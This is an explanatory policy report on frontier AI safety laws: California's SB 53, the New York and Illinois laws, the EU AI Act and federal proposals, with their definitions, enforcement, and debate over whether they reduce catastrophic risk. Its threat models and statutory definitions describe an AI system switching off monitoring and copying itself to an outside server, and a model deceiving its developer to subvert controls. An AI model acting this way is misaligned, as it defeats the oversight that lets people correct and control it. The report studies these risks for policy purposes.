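# Whether Frontier AI Safety Laws Reduce Catastrophic Risk, and Why People Disagree

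## What do frontier AI safety laws require, and which harms do they count as catastrophic?

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to assess the risk of very large harms, publish their plans for managing it, and report serious incidents to the government. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act, and Congress is considering a stronger bill. People disagree about whether these laws make a disaster less likely, and they often have different ideas of how one would happen.

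The three American state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, until it performs well. The number of operations this takes is called training compute. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need some 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips at full speed would need about four months. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. However, it is only an indirect measure of danger, since two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

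Much of the dispute is about threat models, a term from computer security. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, with which capabilities, and how likely each step is. In one, a man with a little laboratory training gets around a chatbot's safeguards, follows its instructions to grow a pathogen, and releases it in an airport. In another, nobody intends harm, but a company gives an AI system wide access to its computers, and the system switches off the monitoring and copies itself to an outside server. Each such route from an AI capability to a large harm is called a harm pathway. A duty to publish safety tests might help with one of these pathways and do nothing about the other. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools already available.

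### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers, which have the heaviest duties. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Compute used for later fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold for a frontier model. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

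Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the company would treat a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights against theft, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The statute sets none of the thresholds and requires each company to follow its own plan, whether strict or undemanding. Companies may revise their plans but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

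A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report covers the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

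A large frontier developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It does this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, and internal use does not trigger a public report.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. From January 2027, the office will produce an anonymized summary each year.

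The whistleblower chapter protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

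Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face that penalty.

### Which harms count

Most of these duties depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk", which has a narrower meaning in SB 53 than in ordinary speech. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It can arise from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, so the definition covers models that are never released. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause.

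A harm counts as catastrophic only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if property damage or loss exceeds $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

All of the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model in ten thousand separate frauds costing $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The same condition excludes harms that build up gradually without a distinct event.

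In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

For cyberattacks, the middle item mainly covers a model acting alone. An AI agent that attacks a power grid while nobody is watching falls within the definition, but a hacker who directs the same model through the same attack, step by step, probably does not, because a human is supervising. The statute does cover help to a human attacker when weapons of mass destruction are involved. It also requires both a listed kind of conduct and harm on the stated scale, which summaries can get wrong. The Future of Privacy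 Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, lists the casualty figures and the kinds of conduct as if any one would be enough.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. It does not cover lawful activity of the federal government, or harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. It also excludes information that was already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model. For example, a developer can cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that the information was already available.

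"Critical safety incident" is a separate term, and it determines what developers must report. It has four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

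The theft of a company's best model would not trigger a report until somebody was hurt. Only the deception clause covers a warning sign when nobody has been hurt, and it has two conditions. First, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Safety testers routinely run such evaluations, and this condition keeps the results out of the reporting system. The exemption would not obviously apply if a model deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as its programming skill. Second, the episode must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer would have to judge.

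The California legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

### Five kinds of provision

The laws and bills combine five kinds of measure, which work in different ways and can succeed or fail separately.

- **Disclosure** obliges a developer to tell the public or a regulator what it plans and what its tests found.
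- **Incident reporting** obliges it to tell the government when something has already gone wrong.
- **Outside audit** brings in an independent party. A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its own plan; an adequacy assessment checks whether the plan is good enough.
- **A power to block a release** lets the government, or a rule that courts enforce, keep a particular model off the market.
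- **A limit on the pace of development** restrains how fast developers may build more capable models, whatever the tests show about any one of them.

SB 53 consists almost entirely of disclosure and incident-reporting requirements, with whistleblower protections to support them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes its predecessor, SB 1047, as a stricter version of the law. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. The enacted text requires developers only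 to describe how they use third parties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered a narrower standard than California's. Amendments in March 2026 rewrote the act to resemble California's SB 53, but with a shorter reporting deadline and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

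Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the other two laws in definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill, as it passed the legislature, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Particle News, *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*).

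The EU's AI Act defines harm much more broadly. Its "systemic risk" includes serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm need not involve a minimum number of deaths or come from a single incident. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

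| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| **Models** | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Presumed over 10^25 operations |
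| **Harm** | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in California | As in California | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage by listed routes, or comparably grave harm | Broad effects on health, safety, security, rights or society |
| **Disclosure** | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Safety protocol, with redactions | Technical documentation for regulators; public summary of training data |
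| **Incident reporting** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Outside audit** | None | None | Annual, from January 2028 | Annual, from 2026 | No annual audit; the Commission can evaluate models |
| **Power to block a release** | None | None | None | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
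| **Limit on pace** | None | None | None | None | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws bind companies across the country in practice, because a developer publishes one framework for all its customers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework that came about without federal action. Federal law could still override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Donald Trump has already tried to weaken state AI rules by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that his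 December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those rules in court.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. The bill contains four of the five kinds of provision.

The bill's coverage depends on spending as well as revenue. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs in the past 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in costs. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore face the full framework and audit duties, even though SB 53 would treat it as a small developer.

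The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also close some of the gaps in California's law. The bill counts help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" as a catastrophic risk, so it can cover a human hacker who uses an AI assistant. Theft of model weights and loss of control would be critical safety incidents even if no one is hurt. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred.

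Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit. The very large ones would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether their safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months. It would base that judgment on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a far more open question than whether a company followed its own plan. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

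The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewal requires a new finding, and the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at a hearing if the developer contests it. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting.

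That exchange is now in doubt. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so any version will have to be reintroduced in a House with a Democratic majority.

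Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, instead discussed a "duty of care", a general obligation on developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it deems unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, though what would count as "reasonable" remained unclear. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November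 election. Cruz has since said he hopes the two parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Also on September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee these measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories left room for legislation, agreeing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’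 But Voluntary*.

Trump had suggested two weeks earlier that existing powers were enough, and a new statute would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will hold well under two-thirds of the seats in each. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 4, 2026) predicts a difficult fight for them even with help from some Republicans.

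Limits on pace remain the least developed of the five kinds. In mid-September, leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, but none of the accord's four commitments limits its pace. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches and even for bans on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Among the detailed proposals, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to limiting pace. Its emergency orders could halt a model's development as well as its release, but each order would apply to a single developer and require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

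## By what steps could such a law reduce risk, and which step does each side doubt?

A law reduces risk only if somebody learns something because of it and somebody then does something they would not otherwise have done. A safety plan published on a company's website, for example, does not by itself stop a pathogen or a rogue AI agent. The five kinds of provision differ in who has to learn what and who can act on it.

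### How each kind of provision is meant to work

Disclosure could reduce risk in three steps. First, the developer writes down how it tests its models and guards against misuse. Second, outsiders, such as journalists, researchers, customers and rival companies, compare its conduct with what it wrote. Third, if the two differ, the developer's reputation suffers, the attorney general sues, or legislators use the public record to justify a stricter law. A developer that expects these consequences may improve its practices before anyone complains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, predicts a "race to the top", in which companies adopt the best safety practices because everyone can see which companies have not. The report also describes transparency as often insufficient without separate verification. It includes a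 2024 index of leading developers' voluntary disclosures, in which they averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

Whistleblower protection gives outsiders a second way to make the comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a company may not break any existing law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, so laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct may not help an employee who objects. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, which lets an employee report a failure to do so as a violation. However, the special protections cover only some employees, which *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to late amendments.

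Incident reporting requires more steps. Suppose a model at one company disables a monitoring tool. The staff must notice, recognize the event as reportable and file a report. An official who understands the report must then warn other developers in time for them to check their own models. Much of the benefit comes from that warning, because models often share weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites research in which the same jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, worked on many language models.

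Each step can fail. Compliance is low even in some mandatory reporting systems, such as the one for vaccine reactions. The California report expects better results where companies share an interest in the problem or get some legal protection for reporting. Evaluating the reports also takes money and expertise. Nebhnani, in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, quotes David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who says SB 53's effect will depend on whether the state offices that receive the reports can evaluate them. Finally, reporting can't prevent a catastrophe that is itself the first serious incident.

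An outside auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company kept its safety promises. A compliance audit does this, but judging whether the promises were strong enough takes an adequacy assessment. Both require an auditor who is independent of the company paying for the work, and someone with power has to read the results. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both lost their audit requirements before becoming law, the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But in September 2026 California adopted two laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

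Disclosure leaves it to others to act on evidence of danger, while a power to block a release lets the government act itself. For a block to work, the evidence has to reach an official before the model is released, the official has to judge it serious enough, and the order has to survive a court challenge. The power doesn't help if the tests miss the danger. Most of its effect may come without any order, because a developer that fears a refusal has a reason to test more thoroughly. An order mainly delays the release, perhaps by a few months, which gives software companies time to fix flaws or the developer time to add safeguards. The delay helps only while no other company offers an equally capable model.

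A limit on the pace of development could reduce risk even if nobody finds a danger in a particular model. If all the leading developers move more slowly, safety researchers, software vendors and legislators have longer to prepare for each new level of capability. But if the limit does not cover an equally advanced rival, it gains little time and could give the lead to a less careful company.

### A formula for the disagreement

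A simple formula captures what these chains have in common:

share of risk removed = sum over pathways of w × c × d × a × (1 − s)

For each harm pathway, the letters stand for:

- **w**, the pathway's share of total catastrophic risk;
- **c**, the covered share, meaning the part of the pathway's risk that runs through developers the law binds;
- **d**, detection, the chance that a measure the law requires reveals the danger in time;
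- **a**, action, the chance that what it reveals leads to an effective step that nobody would have taken without the law;
- **s**, displacement, the part of the prevented harm that returns by a route the law does not cover, for example because an attacker switches to another model.

The result is a fraction of whatever risk exists. To get the absolute reduction, multiply it by the total risk.

The formula treats the factors as independent, which is a simplification. A clear warning is easier to act on than a vague one, so detection and action tend to rise together. A stricter law might increase both action and displacement if it pushed developers or users toward places it does not cover. The formula also leaves out harm that a law might cause, for instance by publicizing a weakness that attackers then use. Its main use is to show where people disagree, since two people who argue about whether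 "the law works" may agree on four of the factors and differ widely on the fifth.

The numbers below are invented. Reader A thinks half of the risk comes from AI systems that escape control at a few large companies. Reader B worries most about cyberattacks and expects many of them to involve models the law doesn't cover. Reader B also assigns a quarter of the risk to diffuse harms that build up without any single event.

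| | w | c | d | a | s | Share of total risk removed (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A** | | | | | | |
| Biology | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 6.48% |
| Cyber | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.30% |
| Loss of control | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10.69% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | | about 19% |
| **Reader B** | | | | | | |
| Biology | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.19% |
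| Cyber | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.36% |
| Loss of control | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14% |
| Diffuse harms | 0.25 | 0 | – | – | – | 0% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | | about 0.7% |

A's estimates are all moderate, with only about even odds for detection and action. Multiplied together, they imply that the law removes less than a fifth of the risk.

In this example, A and B's fear of different disasters explains only a minor part of their disagreement. If B adopted A's weights for the disasters and kept everything else, B's total would rise only to about 1.9%. If A adopted B's weights, A's total would fall to about 11%, still some 16 times B's original figure. Most of the gap comes from coverage, detection, action and displacement together. Persuading B to accept A's figures for any one of these four would still leave B's total below 2%.

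Different estimates of total risk widen the gap further. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period at 5% and B puts it at 0.1%. A would then put the chance that the law prevents a catastrophe at about 1 in 100, and B at about 7 in a million. They might reasonably disagree about whether the law is worth its compliance costs.

### Four positions and what each one doubts

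People who call the present laws a useful first step mostly doubt that anyone knows enough yet to write stricter ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, while delay may leave society exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence, since companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check the claims. In the formula's terms, the law improves detection now, and a better-informed later law supplies much of the action. Support for this view crosses party lines. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than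 detailed rules can follow.

The position depends on having time for a second step. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to go beyond SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation, getting fuller information about serious incidents and preparing for recursive self-improvement. If a disaster came before California did any of this, the evidence would be of little use.

Others accept the danger but think the laws are far too weak. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues against copying California's law at the federal level. ARI doubts the detection step because SB 53 contains no systematic check on whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement has to wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Its other objections mostly concern action. A company could state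 that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. The law itself would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use, although the framework the company wrote for itself might. ARI also objects that the law gives no official the power to respond to an emergency.

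The remaining complaint concerns the covered share. California can amend its definitions fairly easily, but Congress might take years to update a federal law that had fallen behind the technology, so ARI wants an agency that can adjust which models and developers the law covers. Later bills address several of these complaints. Illinois added a compliance audit, and the FRONTIER Act would add adequacy assessments and emergency orders. But ARI had held up New York's RAISE Act as an example to follow because it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and New York removed that ban when it amended the act in March 2026.

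Groups that campaign for a halt to frontier development, such as PauseAI, take the doubt about action further. They argue that if nobody knows how to make a much more capable system safe, a developer that detects the danger can do nothing effective except stop building it. Of the five kinds of provision, only a limit on pace would require that in general.

A third group doubts that there is much catastrophic risk to reduce, or thinks society can address it better in other ways. In *The Right and Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Lomasky calls it "hysteria" to claim that AI threatens human existence without discussing a mechanism, and she is more concerned with biased and incompetent systems. Her demand for a mechanism, in effect a threat model, is fair, but it is a weaker objection to SB 53 than to some of the rhetoric around it, because the statute names particular routes to harm. The statute also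 covers incidents with 51 or more deaths or serious injuries, so a reader could dismiss talk of extinction and still think an incident of that size worth guarding against.

Others in this group, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in "AI as Normal Technology", put more weight on resilience, which protects people whichever model an attacker uses. If an attacker can easily switch to a model the law does not cover, restrictions on covered models achieve little, but a repaired software flaw still protects people. Such switching would lower the share of risk a law removes, whereas low total risk shrinks the law's absolute benefit without changing that share.

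The last position is that the danger may be real but that such a law is the wrong instrument, or comes from the wrong level of government. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) objects to the instrument. It warns that rules triggered by a model's characteristics, such as training compute, may quickly go out of date, and it proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful systems, much as American law already regulates banks and insurers. SB 53's revenue threshold only partly answers this doubt about coverage, because the law still applies only to companies with a model above the compute threshold. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects new technology statutes altogether and prefers the common law, the general rules that courts have built up case by case. Courts can order compensation for almost any kind of harm, but they usually act after the harm has happened, and a company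 cannot pay out more than it is worth, which weakens the deterrent against the most costly disasters.

In its *OSTP AI Comments 2025*, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asks Congress to override state and local laws on how companies design and train AI models, but to let states keep enforcing general laws such as consumer protection. ICLE's stated aim is a uniform national market, so its argument is mainly about cost. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their preferences on the whole country. Supporters could cite this national reach in the laws' favor, since a state law's covered share is high only because developers apply one safety framework everywhere.

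Many people hold more than one of these views. For example, a person can think SB 53 is far too weak and also want Congress to replace it.

### What disclosure rules have done in other industries

Much of the disagreement between the first two positions is about whether disclosure leads to action. Governments have required disclosure in other fields for decades, with mixed results. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies and rated eight of them in detail against the published research. They judged three highly effective (including corporate financial reporting), three moderately effective and two ineffective.

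To count as effective, a policy had to change conduct in the direction its makers intended. Nutrition labels can change behavior without reducing heart disease, for example if shoppers respond by choosing cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat.

Fung and colleagues describe a cycle in which users, such as investors or shoppers, receive information and change what they do, and the companies that disclosed it notice the change and respond. The information therefore has to enter the routine decisions of both groups. For each group, it must matter to their goals, reach them at a time and in a form that fits how they decide, and make sense to them.

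Mortgage disclosure is a success by this standard. American banks must publish data on their home lending, which can reveal discrimination. Few mortgage applicants look at the figures, but community organizations and federal regulators do. They have leverage when a bank wants to merge with another, because the bank must then satisfy regulators about its lending to local communities. Executives become very sensitive to a poor record at that point, though they pay the data much less attention in day-to-day business.

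Mandatory notice of plant closings is a failure. Large employers must announce a closure or mass layoff sixty days in advance, but Fung and colleagues found that the policy hardly altered their behavior. It meets nearly every condition except timing. The notice is simple and cheap, and workers care about it a great deal, but management makes the decision long before announcing it, so workers and their communities learn of it too late to change it.

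Frontier AI laws meet the conditions fairly well on the companies' side. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of large developers at roughly five to eight. These companies care about their reputations and can easily see what critics write about them. Some also gain from the rules. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 turns existing practice into law and that Anthropic endorsed it for broadly that reason. Such gains should help the law last, since Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems tend to weaken over time unless some of the disclosing companies benefit and organized groups represent the users. But the overlap with existing practice also limits how much can be credited to the law, because action in the formula counts only steps that would not have happened otherwise. If a company already runs the tests, the law adds something only when the company would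 otherwise stop.

The users' side of disclosure is weaker. Car buyers can protect themselves by checking a rollover rating, but choosing a different chatbot doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic. The people most at risk are often not customers, so researchers, journalists, business customers and officials have to read the disclosures and respond to them instead. The disclosures are hard for them to interpret because each developer sets its own danger thresholds, and in June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found no common standard for measuring how much AI increases what people can do.

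A bad common measure can mislead too. American factories report toxic releases in pounds, and journalists treated the totals as a ranking of health risk. According to Fung and colleagues, companies responded by cutting pounds, which did not always reduce the danger, and some made "paper reductions" by changing how they estimated their releases. AI developers under pressure to improve a published safety score might likewise raise the score without reducing the danger.

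The required disclosures come at different times. A transparency report comes out with the model it describes, so, like a plant-closing notice, it follows the decision. The safety framework comes out earlier, so outsiders can learn what the company ought to do before it decides on a release. Summaries of risk from internal use can also arrive well before a release, but only the California Office of Emergency Services sees them.

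Above all, the state laws lack an equivalent of the bank merger, a moment when the company needs something and critics can hold its record against it. Government contracts could create such a moment, since officials need information about a model before they buy it. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models before release, but under voluntary agreements with five developers, according to CSIS. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would create such a moment by law, though only in cases of imminent catastrophic risk.

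*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines requirements in California and the European Union to describe the data used to train AI models. It identifies three problems: the required summaries often lack the information that would serve the stated goal, regulators have little means of checking them, and it is unclear how the disclosures would change what developers do. The second problem also applies to safety disclosures. An outsider cannot tell by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities before giving its own staff access.

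### Can a uniform rule tell careful companies from careless ones?

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer starts from that difficulty in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), which treats regulation as a problem of asymmetric information. A regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behavior. The company knows this and behaves strategically.

The argument can be applied to a disclosure duty that is the same for everyone. Suppose one developer spends heavily on safety testing and another spends very little. Both must publish a framework, both can hire people who know what a good one looks like, and writing it costs the careless company no more than the careful one. The two documents look alike, so readers learn little about which company is dangerous, and detection in the formula is low where it matters most.

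Economists usually respond to this kind of problem by offering a choice. A regulator might let each developer choose between frequent inspections and full liability for any accident. A careful company expects few accidents and can accept the liability, while a careless one would prefer inspections, so a company's choice gives the regulator some evidence of how careful it is. This works less reliably for catastrophes, because full liability does little to deter a company that the accident would bankrupt anyway. Fryer's own evidence comes from his work with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms for fear of discrimination suits. It shows that legal exposure can drive out useful products, but it is weak evidence about safety frameworks.

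The "trust but verify" approach that Singer and colleagues defend offers an answer to the objection that a careless company can copy a careful rival's framework. Copying becomes risky once an employee, an auditor or the attorney general can show that the company did not run the tests it described. The frameworks then start to help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. How much they help depends on the chance of exposure and the consequences for the company. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so most of the deterrent has to come from bad publicity, lost business or penalties for repeated violations.

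Supporters of such laws can cite a precedent from Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. New York introduced cybersecurity rules for financial institutions in 2017 and extended data-security duties to other businesses in 2019. Companies had to adopt security programs, document them and report breaches, and the state could enforce the rules. Transformer notes that Wall Street did not leave New York, which is a good answer to the claim that such rules drive companies away. To answer Fryer, supporters would also need evidence that breaches became rarer, or that regulators could tell well-protected companies from badly protected ones.

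Illinois's compliance audits, which begin in January 2028, will provide a more direct test. They should make it harder for a careless developer to publish a strict framework and ignore it. The developer could still pass by publishing a lax framework and following it, and readers would then have to notice that it was lax.

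## How fast will AI capabilities grow, and can law keep up?

The first audits under Illinois's law come eighteen months after its enactment. Whether that is a short wait depends on how much AI models change in the meantime. People who expect different rates of change tend to want different laws.

### Three models of growth

In the recursive self-improvement model, progress speeds up because AI helps to produce better AI. Developers already use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor training. If a better model makes researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and makes them faster again. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, puts the idea into an equation:

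pace of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability a laboratory has reached, K is its total compute, and x is the share of compute it spends on making models more capable. The exponent ε lies between 0 and 1, so extra compute has diminishing returns. If ε is one half, halving research compute slows capability growth to about 71% of its previous pace. The feedback comes from φ(F), the productivity of research compute when the laboratory's best model helps to use it. In Gan's main scenario, φ rises tenfold in 18 months as AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts.

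The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can also weaken, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and the parts of research that AI cannot speed up become bottlenecks. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the researcher's output would only double, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

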